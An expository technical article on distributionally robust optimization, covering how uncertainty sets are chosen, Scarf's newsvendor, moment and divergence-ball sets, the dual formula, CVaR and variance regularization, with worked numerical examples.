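# Distributionally robust optimization and the choice of uncertainty set

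## Training against the worst distribution in a set

Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) trains a model, or makes some other decision under uncertainty, to do well on the worst probability distribution in a chosen set. In machine learning, the set usually surrounds the distribution that produced the training data. Ordinary training minimizes the average loss on those data, which is sensible when the model will later be used on more data of the same kind. DRO assumes only that the later data will follow some distribution in the set, and it optimizes for the least favorable one. Operations researchers have worked on such problems since 1958. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, place DRO between stochastic programming, which optimizes the expected result under one known distribution, and robust optimization, which leaves out probabilities and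 optimizes for the worst single outcome.

The uncertainty set is an assumption about how the data distribution can change after training. A set that is too narrow leaves out changes that do happen, but widening it too far lowers accuracy because the model is also trained to handle changes that never occur.

### Loss, training data and distribution shift

A loss function ℓ(θ; x, y) measures how bad a model's prediction is for an input x whose correct label is y, where θ stands for the model's parameters. In classification the simplest loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, and its average is the error rate. The training distribution P is the probability distribution from which the training examples (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ) come. Nobody observes P itself, so ordinary training, which statisticians call empirical risk minimization (ERM), works with the average over the sample:

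$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(\theta;x_i,y_i).$$

With enough examples, this average comes close to the expected loss under P, and a model that does well on the sample does about as well on fresh examples from P, but it need not do well on examples from other distributions. A *distribution shift* is a difference between the training and deployment distributions. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) assembled ten datasets in *WILDS* with shifts that arise in practice, including tumor detection in a hospital absent from the training data and animal recognition with new camera traps. Ordinary training gave substantially worse results outside the training distribution on all ten, partly because the benchmark includes only shifts that cause a drop in performance. They left out several realistic shifts that caused no drop.

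The joint distribution of inputs and labels is the product P(x) · P(y | x), and either factor can change. A *covariate shift* changes P(x), so different inputs occur but the relation between input and label stays fixed. A *label-relation shift* changes P(y | x), so the same input tends to carry a different label. Liu, Wang and colleagues, in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, measured one of each using US census records and models that predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. For the covariate shift, they stayed within California, drew 80% of the training data from people aged 25 or under, and reversed the proportions in the test data. Accuracy fell by 11.2 percentage points, and their decomposition attributed none of the fall to the label relation. When they tested a California model on data from Puerto Rico, accuracy fell by 10.3 points, and the decomposition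 attributed 89% of that fall to the label relation. The same recorded facts went with different incomes for college-educated people in business and education jobs, among others.

The two drops are about equally large but call for different remedies. A single model can in principle be right in both places under covariate shift, but under label-relation shift the best models for California and Puerto Rico give different answers to the same input, so improving on one place may mean getting worse on the other. Liu and colleagues expect this to be less of a problem with images and text, where people assign the label by looking at the input, than with tables, which omit many of the causes of the outcome. In their tabular data, label-relation shift accounted for most of the drop in at least four fifths of the 169 pairs of distributions with a large drop. Wang, Liu and colleagues again found it to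 be the most common kind of shift in *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (2023, last revised in August 2025), an enlarged version of the study.

In a *subpopulation shift*, the data are a mixture of groups, and only the shares of the groups change. Koh and colleagues write the training distribution as a weighted sum of group distributions, P = Σ q_g P_g, and let the weights q_g differ in deployment while each P_g stays fixed. One of their models classified land use from satellite images with 55.3% accuracy in the Americas and 32.8% in Africa, so its overall accuracy depended heavily on where the images came from. They treat the hospital and camera-trap cases separately, since those involve groups in deployment that were absent from training.

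Subpopulation shift overlaps with covariate shift and label-relation shift. If the input x records which group an example belongs to, a change in the groups' shares of the data alters P(x) alone and is a covariate shift. If the group is hidden and the groups relate inputs to labels differently, the same change appears as a label-relation shift. The missing variables behind the Puerto Rico result could have this effect.

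### The minimax problem

Let U be a set of distributions that could occur in deployment, the *uncertainty set* (operations research calls it an ambiguity set). DRO solves

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{Q\in U}\ \mathbb{E}_{Q}\big[\ell(\theta;x,y)\big].$$

The inner maximum, the largest expected loss over the distributions in U, is the *robust loss* of the model θ. When U contains only the training distribution, the problem reduces to ordinary training. A common way to build a larger U is to include every distribution within a fixed distance, the *radius*, of the training data. Divergence balls, with radius ρ, contain distributions that reweight the training examples. Wasserstein balls, with radius ε, also contain distributions that shift the examples themselves.

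The formula describes a game in which a learner picks θ, and then an imagined opponent, the *adversary*, sees θ and picks the distribution in U on which θ performs worst. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2018), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, explain that when U is a divergence ball, the adversary puts more weight on examples with high loss and less on the rest, within a budget. The learner then minimizes the reweighted loss.

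In DRO, the adversary changes the distribution after the decision is made, so the damage cannot be undone. Blanchet, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics*, use this order to distinguish DRO from classical robust statistics, which deals with outliers and measurement errors. In robust statistics, the data are corrupted before the statistician sees them, so the statistician can try to undo the damage. The natural method is to search a set of candidate distributions for the one that fits best, which means minimizing over both θ and Q. The statistician would therefore discard a corrupted record with a huge loss, while the DRO adversary would give it more weight. *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning* (2026) presents the pessimistic and optimistic objectives together and adds an intermediate one, which requires robustness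 to most perturbations instead of all.

If θ* solves the robust problem, its expected loss under every Q in U is at most its robust loss, and no other θ has a smaller bound of this kind. Duchi and Namkoong (2018) state this guarantee and its limit in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*. On a shifted distribution that is not the worst one, the robust model may well do worse than the ordinary one. The guarantee does not cover distributions outside U.

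They also simulated this trade-off by training a linear classifier with five input variables on 100 examples, on average a tenth of them mislabeled. In the test data, they rotated the direction that separates the two classes by increasing amounts until every label was flipped. With no rotation, ordinary training had the lowest average loss and the most robust version had the highest. As the rotation grew, this order reversed.

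### Two models and two groups

Suppose that a majority group makes up 90% of the training data and a minority group 10%. Model A errs on 5% of the majority and 40% of the minority. Model B errs on 10% and 15%. If p is the minority's share, the error rates in percent are

$$\text{A}: 5+35p, \qquad \text{B}: 10+5p.$$

| Minority share p | Error of A | Error of B |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (training) | 8.5% | 10.5% |
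| 16.7% | 10.8% | 10.8% |
| 50% | 22.5% | 12.5% |
| 100% | 40% | 15% |

Ordinary training selects A, which is two points better on the training distribution. Now let U contain every mixture in which the minority's share is at most 50%. Both models do worse on the minority, so the adversary raises its share to 50%. The worst cases are then 22.5% for A and 12.5% for B, which makes B the robust choice. The adversary has made each minority example five times as probable as in training and each majority example five ninths as probable. These factors are *likelihood ratios*, and much of the theory of divergence balls consists of rules about how large they may get.

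The choice depends only on the largest share that U permits. The two error rates are equal at p = 1/6, so the robust problem still picks A with a limit of 15% but picks B with a limit of 20%. Nothing in the training data favors one limit over the other. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) uses the largest possible set, which contains all mixtures of groups named in advance. The expected loss is linear in the shares, so it is highest when all the weight is on the worst group. The robust loss is therefore that group's loss, which is 40% for A and 15% for B.

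The minimax objective also doesn't depend on how likely each distribution in the set is. Someone who gave the 50% share a one-in-ten chance, and otherwise expected no change, would compute an expected error of 9.9% for A and 10.7% for B and would stay with A. DRO with the 50% limit selects B regardless. That is reasonable when nobody can put a probability on the shift or when a failure on the minority would be very harmful. Otherwise, the protection may not be worth the two extra percentage points of error.

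### A shrinking radius and a fixed radius

People use uncertainty sets for two purposes, which are often confused. The first is to cover sampling error. Even if deployment data come from exactly P, the distribution of the learner's n training examples differs somewhat from P by chance. A set wide enough to cover this difference protects against overfitting. The difference shrinks as n grows, so the radius should shrink toward zero. In the limit, as Kuhn and colleagues note, the robust problem becomes the ordinary one under the true distribution. The second purpose is to cover a real change between training and deployment. More training data from the old hospitals won't make a new hospital resemble them, so the radius stays fixed as n grows.

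In the two-group example, if the error rates of A and B are known, the learner has to estimate only the minority's share, here at 10%. With 50 examples, a set that extends two standard errors above this estimate reaches about 18.5%, and the learner chooses B. With 100 examples, the set reaches 16%, just below the switching point, and the learner chooses A. With 10,000 examples, it reaches only 10.6%. However, if the set is meant to allow for a real rise to 50%, the learner chooses B at every sample size.

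For divergence balls, Duchi and Namkoong give the corresponding rule, which is to use a radius of ρ/n when the goal is good performance on the true training distribution and a constant ρ when the goal is robustness to shift. The radius falls as 1/n, although a standard error falls only as 1/√n, because for small changes these divergences grow with the square of the change. Hu and colleagues make the same distinction between their own fixed radius and the decaying one in earlier work. Statistical theory helps a good deal in choosing a decaying radius. Blanchet and colleagues write that the right size for a fixed radius depends on the decision maker's attitude to risk as well as on the sample, and that choosing it is not purely a statistical problem.

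Theory has mostly followed the first purpose. Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, observe that most existing bounds on performance need a radius that vanishes as n grows, which in effect makes DRO a tool against overfitting and leaves large shifts aside. Their own analysis keeps a given deployment distribution T in view. For a Wasserstein ball U of radius ε around the training distribution, they bound the excess loss of the robust model on T by

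$$L\cdot\min_{Q\in U} W(Q,T)\;+\;C(\varepsilon)\;+\;\text{terms that do not depend on }\varepsilon.$$

W is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that probability mass must move to turn one distribution into another, and L limits how fast the loss can change as an example moves. The first term is the gap between the set and T. Each unit of radius reduces that gap by one unit until the set reaches T. The penalty C(ε) keeps growing with the radius, so enlarging the set beyond that point only increases the bound. The corresponding bound for ordinary training has no penalty but includes the full distance from P to T. Both are upper bounds, so they show how robust training could help but do not prove that it beats ordinary training on a particular T. Computing the best radius also requires knowing something about T, such as how far it is from P.

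### Cues that work only in training

A minority group can be any set of examples on which a shortcut fails, not only a group of people. Sagawa and colleagues pasted photographs of waterbirds and landbirds onto water and land backgrounds so that bird and background usually matched. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed a waterbird on land. A classifier that relied on the background and got all 56 wrong would lose only 1.2 percentage points of average training accuracy on them, so optimizing the average does little to make it learn what the birds look like. The image networks that Sagawa and colleagues trained in the ordinary way scored 97.3% on average in testing but 60.0% on the worst combination of bird and background. A cue that correlates with the label in training but not in deployment is usually called a *spurious correlation*, and *Change is Hard* (2023) lists it among four basic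 types of subpopulation shift. A model that depends on such a cue has the profile of model A above. An adversary who can raise the share of mismatched images increases the loss from relying on the cue.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) extends the argument to agents that learn by trial and error. If the cheese in a maze almost always lies in one corner, an agent that heads for the corner and ignores the cheese earns nearly the best possible average reward. The paper's remedy is an adversary that selects the mazes with the greatest *regret*, the shortfall from the best achievable result in the same maze. The adversary can keep moving the cheese until the agent follows it. In the limit of idealized training, this provably removes the wrong goal, while training on the average does not. Minimizing the worst regret is also less conservative than minimizing the worst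 loss. If the minority's share in the two-group example can lie anywhere from 10% up to some limit, minimizing the worst regret switches from A to B at a limit of 23.3%, while minimizing the worst loss switches at 16.7%. The regret threshold is higher because regret also counts the two points by which B is worse than A when the share stays at 10%.

All of this requires the set to include distributions in which the cue fails. If the training images showed only waterbirds on water and landbirds on land, reweighting them could not produce a mismatched image, and a classifier that used only the background would have zero error under every distribution in the set.

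## From known means and variances to divergence balls (1958 to 2013)

The earliest uncertainty sets described a distribution by a few summary numbers. In 1958 Herbert Scarf, who Kuhn and colleagues say is usually considered the field's founder, studied a seller who knows only the mean and variance of demand for a product. Sets of this kind dominated early research. They have a defect that more data can't fix, and by 2013 it had led researchers to build sets around the recorded data instead.

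### Scarf's newsvendor

Each morning, before knowing the demand D, a newsvendor chooses the number q of papers to buy. Each paper costs c and sells for v, and unsold papers are worthless by evening. The *critical ratio* r = 1 − c/v is the profit on a sold paper as a share of its price. A vendor who knew the distribution of demand would order its r-quantile, the quantity that demand stays below with probability r. If a paper costs $1 and sells for $10, then r = 0.9, and the vendor should accept running out on one day in ten.

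Scarf's vendor knows only the mean μ and the standard deviation σ, so the uncertainty set contains every distribution of non-negative demand with those two values. All these distributions have the same mean, so their expected profits at a given q differ only through the expected shortage, E[(D − q)₊], where (x)₊ equals x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. To find its largest value, write the shortage as

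$$(D-q)_+=\tfrac12\big(|D-q|+D-q\big).$$

The average of |D − q| is at most the square root of the average of (D − q)², which is σ² + (q − μ)². Hence

$$\mathbb{E}[(D-q)_+]\ \le\ \tfrac12\Big(\sqrt{\sigma^2+(q-\mu)^2}-(q-\mu)\Big).$$

Equality requires |D − q| to take a single value. The adversary therefore places all demand at just two points, one below the order and one equally far above it. (If the lower point would be negative, the worst distribution still has two points, and one of them is zero.) Das, Dhara and Natarajan (2018), in *On the heavy-tail behavior of the distributionally robust newsvendor*, give the order that minimizes the worst case:

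$$q^*=\mu+\frac{\sigma}{2}\cdot\frac{2r-1}{\sqrt{r(1-r)}}\quad\text{if } r>\frac{\sigma^2}{\mu^2+\sigma^2},$$

and zero if r is below that threshold. Apart from the case of a zero order, the vendor buys more than the mean demand when a missed sale costs more than a leftover paper, and less when it costs less, as *Robust knapsack ordering for a partially-informed newsvendor with budget constraint* (2023) notes.

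With a mean demand of 100, a standard deviation of 30 and r = 0.9, Scarf's order is 140. The worst distribution with that mean and standard deviation has a demand of 90 with probability 0.9 and 190 with probability 0.1. The vendor earns at least $810 on average under any distribution in the set. If demand is normal, the best order is 138, and ordering 140 instead lowers the expected profit of about $847 by less than ten cents.

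So the protection costs the vendor almost nothing here, even though nobody would expect demand to always be either 90 or 190. The adversary's demand distribution also changes with the order, which real demand wouldn't do. If the vendor ordered 150, the two points would move to about 92 and 208. Das and colleagues quote a complaint by Wang, Glynn and Ye that a decision made against such a distribution may do poorly in more likely scenarios.

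Scarf found his order very close to the one for normal demand when r lies between 0.05 and 0.95, in an example with mean and variance both equal to 50. When demand is much more variable, his order can be far from the best one for the actual distribution. Suppose demand has mean 50 and standard deviation 50, and a paper costs $5.50 and sells for $10, so r = 0.45. If demand follows an exponential distribution, the best order is about 30 papers, for an average profit of about $61. Scarf's vendor orders nothing, because demand could instead be 0 or 100 with equal probability, which gives the same mean and standard deviation. Each paper up to the hundredth would then bring in $5 on average and cost $5.50.

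Das and colleagues defend the model by arguing that the vendor uses only the order, never the worst distribution. They note that Scarf's order is also the best order for one particular distribution, which is the same for every value of r. It is a Student t distribution with two degrees of freedom in which a lump of probability at zero replaces the lower part. Its variance is infinite, so it lies outside Scarf's set. The order is therefore sensible for somebody who fears rare, very large demand. When r is 0.99 in the normal example above, Scarf's order is 248 and the order for normal demand is 170. In experiments at high critical ratios, Das and colleagues mixed a small amount of heavy-tailed demand into an exponential or lognormal distribution. Scarf's order then did better than the order that was best for the original distribution. This is a good argument for using Scarf's order when the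 vendor worries about running out, but it doesn't justify the model in cases where Scarf's order is zero.

Researchers have also changed the vendor's objective while still assuming limited information about demand. *Reconciling Risk-Aversion Paradoxes in the Distribution-Free Newsvendor Problem* (2025) models a vendor who weights outcomes according to risk aversion. The worst-case distribution can then spread over many levels of low demand, which the paper describes as more realistic than the two-point form.

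### What more data cannot rule out

Suppose the vendor keeps records for a thousand days and the histogram looks like a bell curve. The records give better estimates of the mean and variance, but the distribution on 90 and 190 has exactly that mean and variance, so it would stay in the set even if both numbers were known perfectly. Very different distributions can share the same moments, so a moment set, which is defined by averages such as the mean and variance, can include implausible distributions that ample data could exclude. Kuhn and colleagues give this as the reason researchers moved away from moment sets.

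Chebyshev's inequality gives an idea of how wide the set of distributions with a given mean and variance is. It states that a quantity lies k or more standard deviations from its mean with probability at most 1/k², which is the worst case over the set. For k = 3 the worst case is 11%, compared with 0.27% under a normal distribution.

Delage and Ye (2010), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization Under Moment Uncertainty with Application to Data-Driven Problems*, dealt with a related problem, which is that the vendor has to estimate the mean and variance in the first place. For a single uncertain quantity D with estimates μ̂ and σ̂, their set contains every distribution Q that satisfies

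$$\big(\mathbb{E}_Q[D]-\hat\mu\big)^2\le\gamma_1\hat\sigma^2,\qquad \mathbb{E}_Q\big[(D-\hat\mu)^2\big]\le\gamma_2\hat\sigma^2.$$

γ₁ limits the error in the mean, and γ₂, which is at least 1, limits the spread. Delage and Ye showed how to choose both from the sample size so that the set contains the true distribution with any desired confidence. With more data, γ₁ can approach 0 and γ₂ can approach 1. The set then shrinks toward the set of all distributions with the true mean and at most the true variance, which still includes the two-point distribution.

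Fixing the third, fourth and higher moments would narrow the set further, but Kuhn and colleagues report that the resulting problems are NP-hard in general, meaning that no efficient method for solving all of them is known or expected. Das and colleagues note that even with a single uncertain quantity, the exact bounds for three or four moments involve the roots of cubic and quartic equations.

### Ambiguity aversion and coherent risk measures

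While operations researchers were working with moment sets, economists arrived at the same worst-case rule by studying choices between bets. In Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 thought experiment, one urn holds 50 red and 50 blue balls, and another holds 100 red and blue balls in an unknown mix. Many people would rather draw from the first urn when red pays $100, and also when blue does. No single probability of drawing red from the second urn explains both preferences, since it would have to be both below and above one half.

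Gilboa and Schmeidler's theory of maxmin expected utility (1989) accounts for this by assuming that the person considers a set of probabilities and values each bet by its lowest expected utility over the set. If the probability of red can lie anywhere from 30% to 70%, a risk-neutral person values a bet on either color from the unknown urn at $30 and a bet on the other urn at $50. Kuhn and colleagues treat the theory as a foundation of DRO because a vendor who minimizes the worst expected loss follows the same rule. The theory supports the form of the minimax problem, but the person's own beliefs determine which probabilities are in the set.

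A second route came from finance. A *risk measure* turns an uncertain loss into one number, such as the reserve a bank should hold against it. In 1999 Artzner, Delbaen, Eber and Heath called a risk measure *coherent* if it meets four conditions. If one loss is at least as large as another in every outcome, it must have at least as much risk. Adding a dollar to a loss in every outcome must add a dollar of risk. Doubling a loss must double its risk. Two losses together must have no more risk than the sum of their separate risks, so diversification never increases a bank's total measured risk.

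The largest expected loss over any fixed set of distributions meets all four conditions. The diversification condition holds because the adversary has to pick one distribution for the combined loss but could pick a different one for each loss on its own. Conversely, under a mild continuity condition, every coherent risk measure equals the largest expected loss over some set of distributions. Anyone who picks a coherent rule for weighing large losses has therefore also picked an uncertainty set, even without considering distribution shift.

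### Balls around the recorded data

In *Robust Supervised Learning*, Bagnell (2005) brought a bounded worst case to machine learning by considering test distributions that differ from the training distribution by a limited amount. He noted that applications from robotics to medical diagnosis violate the assumption that the two distributions are the same. His algorithm wraps around existing supervised learning methods and makes them more robust to changes in the inputs.

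Operations researchers were taking a similar approach. Klabjan and coworkers used the chi-squared statistic to define a set of demand distributions for an inventory problem, and Calafiore built portfolios that are robust to any distribution of returns within a given Kullback–Leibler divergence of an estimate. In *Robust Solutions of Optimization Problems Affected by Uncertain Probabilities* (2011, journal version 2013), Ben-Tal, den Hertog and colleagues developed a common treatment of such sets. They wanted a set to agree with the available data, have a statistical meaning, and leave a problem that a computer can solve.

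An *f-divergence* measures the distance between distributions through the likelihood ratio L = Q/P. It is

$$D_f(Q\,\|\,P)=\mathbb{E}_P\big[f(L)\big],$$

where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. The average of L under P is always 1, so convexity ensures that the divergence is never negative. A divergence ball contains every Q with D_f(Q‖P) ≤ ρ that puts no probability outside the support of P, where P in practice is the distribution of the recorded data. One can think of f(L) as the price of giving an example the likelihood ratio L and of ρ as the adversary's budget.

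Ben-Tal and colleagues chose the budget as a statistician would choose a confidence region. If N observations fall into m categories, the ball contains the true probabilities with a confidence of about 95% when

$$\rho=\frac{f''(1)}{2N}\,\chi^2_{m-1,\,0.95},$$

where the last factor is the 95% point of the chi-squared distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom. Suppose that the newsvendor sorts daily demand into five levels and uses the chi-square divergence, for which f''(1) = 1. The radius is 0.047 after 100 days and 0.00047 after 10,000 days. The ball closes in on the true distribution, and the two-point distribution eventually drops out, which never happens with a moment set.

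The drawback is a narrower range of possible demand. Scarf's adversary could put demand at 190 even if recorded demand had never exceeded 150. In a divergence ball, the adversary can only make recorded levels of demand more or less frequent. Ben-Tal and colleagues also allow extra linear conditions on the probabilities, so a vendor who trusts the estimated mean can fix it and still use a ball.

### The dual formula

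The adversary in a divergence ball must choose a weight for every training example, and a large dataset has millions of them. Lagrange multipliers reduce this to a choice of two numbers. Let the n examples have losses ℓ₁, …, ℓₙ under the current model and training probability 1/n each. The adversary solves

$$\max_{L_1,\dots,L_n\ge 0}\ \frac1n\sum_i L_i\ell_i\quad\text{subject to}\quad \frac1n\sum_i L_i=1,\quad \frac1n\sum_i f(L_i)\le\rho.$$

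Attach a multiplier η to the condition that the probabilities sum to one and a multiplier λ ≥ 0 to the budget. This gives the Lagrangian

$$\frac1n\sum_i L_i\ell_i+\eta\Big(1-\frac1n\sum_i L_i\Big)+\lambda\Big(\rho-\frac1n\sum_i f(L_i)\Big).$$

For weights that satisfy both conditions, the η term is zero and the λ term is non-negative, so the Lagrangian is at least as large as the adversary's objective. Its maximum over all non-negative weights, including those that violate the conditions, is therefore an upper bound on the robust loss for every choice of η and λ.

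The next step is to collect the terms that involve each example:

$$\lambda\rho+\eta+\frac1n\sum_i\big[L_i(\ell_i-\eta)-\lambda f(L_i)\big].$$

No term contains more than one example's weight, so each weight can be optimized separately. For λ > 0, the largest value of the bracket is λf\*((ℓᵢ − η)/λ), where f\*(s) = max over t ≥ 0 of {st − f(t)} is the *convex conjugate* of f.

It remains to choose the multipliers that make the upper bound as small as possible. The adversary's objective is linear and the budget is convex. For any ρ > 0, leaving all the weights at 1 satisfies the budget with room to spare. Under these circumstances a standard theorem of convex optimization guarantees that the smallest upper bound equals the robust loss exactly:

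$$\max_{Q:\,D_f(Q\|P)\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]\;=\;\min_{\lambda\ge0,\ \eta}\ \Big\{\lambda\rho+\eta+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_P\Big[f^*\Big(\frac{\ell-\eta}{\lambda}\Big)\Big]\Big\}.$$

This is the *dual formula*. Ben-Tal and colleagues proved it for finitely many scenarios, and Duchi and Namkoong use Shapiro's extension to general distributions. Since the learner also minimizes over θ, the minimax problem becomes a single minimization over θ, λ and η. If the loss is convex in θ, this problem is convex in all three variables. Standard solvers handle problems of moderate size, and researchers later developed stochastic methods for large datasets.

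The derivation also reveals the adversary's weights. A positive weight Lᵢ that maximizes the bracket satisfies

$$f'(L_i)=\frac{\ell_i-\eta}{\lambda}.$$

The slope of f thus determines how fast the weight grows with the loss. If f steepens slowly, large ratios add relatively little to the divergence, so the adversary puts heavy weight on the worst examples. In an investment problem, Ben-Tal and colleagues found that the robust portfolio meets the same optimality conditions as an ordinary portfolio, with the adversary's probabilities in place of the estimated ones, so the robust investor behaves like an ordinary investor with a more pessimistic forecast.

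### Exponential and linear weights

For the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, f(t) = t log t − t + 1. Its slope is log t, so the adversary's weights are exponential in the loss. The conjugate is eˢ − 1, and minimizing over η gives η = λ log E_P[exp(ℓ/λ)]. The formula then needs only one number:

$$\min_{\lambda\ge0}\ \Big\{\lambda\rho+\lambda\log\mathbb{E}_P\big[e^{\ell/\lambda}\big]\Big\},\qquad L_i=\frac{e^{\ell_i/\lambda}}{\mathbb{E}_P[e^{\ell/\lambda}]}.$$

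Each additional unit of loss multiplies an example's weight by e^(1/λ). Every example keeps some weight, though those with low loss may keep very little. Duchi and Namkoong point out that the robust loss is finite only if the average of exp(ℓ/λ) is finite for some λ. This condition holds for any finite dataset, but it can fail for an underlying distribution with a heavy tail of large losses.

The chi-square divergence has f(t) = (t − 1)²/2, with slope t − 1. (Kuhn and colleagues and Ben-Tal and colleagues leave out the factor of one half, so their radius for the same ball is twice as large.) The weights are

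$$L_i=\Big(1+\frac{\ell_i-\eta}{\lambda}\Big)_+.$$

They rise in a straight line with the loss above the cutoff τ = η − λ, and examples with losses below τ get no weight. Substituting the conjugate, ((s + 1)₊² − 1)/2, turns the dual formula into

$$\tau+\frac{\lambda(1+2\rho)}{2}+\frac{1}{2\lambda}\,\mathbb{E}_P\big[(\ell-\tau)_+^2\big].$$

The best λ balances the last two terms, which leaves a minimization over the cutoff alone:

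$$\min_\tau\ \Big\{\tau+\sqrt{1+2\rho}\ \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_P\big[(\ell-\tau)_+^2\big]}\Big\}.$$

When the budget is small enough that no weight reaches zero, this equals the mean loss plus √(2ρ · variance of the loss). The identity became the basis of variance regularization.

### The Cressie–Read family and CVaR

KL and chi-square belong to the *Cressie–Read family*, which has a parameter k:

$$f_k(t)=\frac{t^k-kt+k-1}{k(k-1)}.$$

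Setting k = 2 gives the chi-square divergence, and letting k approach 1 gives KL. As k approaches 0, the divergence becomes KL with its two arguments exchanged, which corresponds to choosing distributions under which the observed data are sufficiently likely. For k > 1, Duchi and Namkoong derive the one-number formula

$$\min_\tau\ \Big\{\tau+c_k\,\mathbb{E}_P\big[(\ell-\tau)_+^{k_*}\big]^{1/k_*}\Big\},\qquad c_k=\big(1+k(k-1)\rho\big)^{1/k},\quad k_*=\frac{k}{k-1}.$$

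The adversary's weights are proportional to the excess loss (ℓ − τ)₊ raised to the power 1/(k − 1), which is 2 for k = 1.5, 1 for k = 2, and 1/2 for k = 3. At a fixed radius, raising k shrinks the ball and lowers the robust loss. A smaller k protects against more concentrated shifts but imposes a stricter condition on the data, because the average of (ℓ − τ)₊ to the power k\* must be finite and k\* increases as k falls toward 1.

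Because L averages 1, the budget on f_k is equivalent to a bound on the k-th moment of the likelihood ratio, E_P[Lᵏ]^(1/k) ≤ c_k. As k grows, the left side approaches the largest value of L. But if ρ is fixed, c_k falls to 1, which permits no reweighting and gives back the mean loss. To get a useful limit, ρ must increase with k so that c_k stays at a constant 1/α. The limiting set contains every distribution that makes no example more than 1/α times as probable as in training.

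The robust loss over this set is the *conditional value at risk* (CVaR) at level α, the average loss on the worst fraction α of the distribution. The adversary multiplies the probabilities of the worst examples by the maximum ratio, 1/α, until they total 1, and assigns zero probability to the rest. CVaR equals the mean loss at α = 1 and approaches the largest loss as α approaches 0.

CVaR also follows directly from the dual formula. Let f(t) be 0 for t between 0 and 1/α and infinite for larger t, so that ratios up to the limit are free and all others are impossible. The conjugate is (s)₊/α. The multiplier λ cancels inside the expectation, and the adversary has no budget left to price, so

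$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha=\min_\tau\ \Big\{\tau+\frac1\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_P\big[(\ell-\tau)_+\big]\Big\}.$$

Take five examples with losses 0, 0, 1, 1 and 3, and let α = 0.4. Since 1/α = 2.5 and each example has probability 1/5, the expression to minimize is τ + 0.5 · Σ(ℓᵢ − τ)₊. It falls linearly from 2.5 at τ = 0 to 2 at τ = 1, then rises at the same rate to 3 at τ = 3, so its minimum is 2. The worst 40% is two examples, with losses 3 and 1, and their average loss is also 2.

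The mean of the five losses is 1. If one sets the radius of each ball so that the robust loss is 2, the adversary reaches the same figure with different weights:

| Set | Each loss of 0 | Each loss of 1 | Loss of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training distribution | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| KL, ρ = 0.357 | 7.1% | 14.3% | 57.1% |
| Chi-square, ρ = 0.417 | 3.3% | 20% | 53.3% |
| CVaR, α = 0.4 | 0% | 25% | 50% |

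In the CVaR row, the loss of 3 gets the maximum allowed weight and the two losses of 1 share the rest. Any other split between those two would give the same expected loss. Of the adversaries in the table, the KL adversary puts the most weight on the worst example, but it also leaves the most weight on the examples that the model already gets right.

CVaR has the simplest interpretation in terms of subpopulations. If a group makes up at least a fraction α of the training data, restricting the distribution to that group multiplies the probability of each member by at most 1/α. The uncertainty set therefore includes the distribution of every such group, even if nobody has identified the group, and CVaR is an upper bound on the average loss in each one.

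The other radii are harder to interpret, but one can calculate how large they must be to include a given shift. In the earlier example of two groups, the minority's share rose from 10% to 50%, with likelihood ratios of 5 for the minority and 5/9 for the majority. A KL ball includes this shift if ρ is at least 0.51, a chi-square ball if ρ is at least 0.89, and the CVaR set if α is at most 0.2. Each of these sets also includes distributions that concentrate on the hardest examples in both groups, because an f-divergence depends only on the sizes of the likelihood ratios and how much of the data has each one, not on which examples have them.

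## Variance regularization and the statistics of divergence balls (mid-2010s)

For a small chi-square ball, the robust loss is the average loss plus a penalty on how much the loss varies between examples. In the mid-2010s, statisticians used this identity to study what robust training guarantees when there is no distribution shift, and whether it improves on ordinary training. They then studied how much data a learner needs when the radius stays fixed to cover a real shift.

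### The variance expansion

Duchi and Namkoong (2016), in *Variance-based regularization with convex objectives*, derive the identity in a few lines. Let ℓ̄ be the mean of the n training losses, s² their variance, and Lᵢ the likelihood ratios that the adversary chooses. Because the ratios average 1, the adversary raises the loss by

$$\frac1n\sum_i L_i\ell_i-\bar\ell=\frac1n\sum_i (L_i-1)(\ell_i-\bar\ell).$$

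By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, an average of products is at most the product of the two root mean squares. The budget limits the average of (Lᵢ − 1)²/2 to ρ, so the root mean square of Lᵢ − 1 is at most √(2ρ). The root mean square of ℓᵢ − ℓ̄ is s. Hence

$$\max_{Q:\,D(Q\|P)\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]\ \le\ \bar\ell+\sqrt{2\rho\, s^2},\qquad\text{with equality if}\quad L_i=1+\sqrt{2\rho}\;\frac{\ell_i-\bar\ell}{s}.$$

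The adversary can use these ratios as long as none of them is negative.

The five losses in the earlier example are 0, 0, 1, 1 and 3, with mean 1 and variance 1.2. At ρ = 0.15, the ratios are 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1 and 2, so the weights are 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4. The robust loss is 0.2 + 0.2 + 1.2 = 1.6, which matches the formula's 1 + √0.36 = 1.6. The weights on the two zero losses reach zero at ρ = 0.6. For larger ρ, the adversary can take no more weight from them, so the formula overstates the robust loss. At ρ = 1, it gives 2.55 instead of the true 2.51.

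### A convex stand-in for the variance

Maurer and Pontil had earlier proposed adding the standard deviation of the loss directly to the training objective, and had proved good guarantees for the result. But this objective was hard to minimize, because the variance of a convex loss need not be convex. Duchi and Namkoong give the example of the loss |θ − x|, where x is −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2 with equal probability. The standard deviation of this loss has two minima, at θ = −0.25 and θ = 0.25, rises between them, and is flat once θ is beyond 2 in either direction. An optimizer that follows the slope of such a function can stop at a point that does not minimize it.

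The robust loss avoids this problem because it is convex whenever the original loss is, as the dual formula showed. A learner can therefore minimize it reliably, for example in logistic regression.

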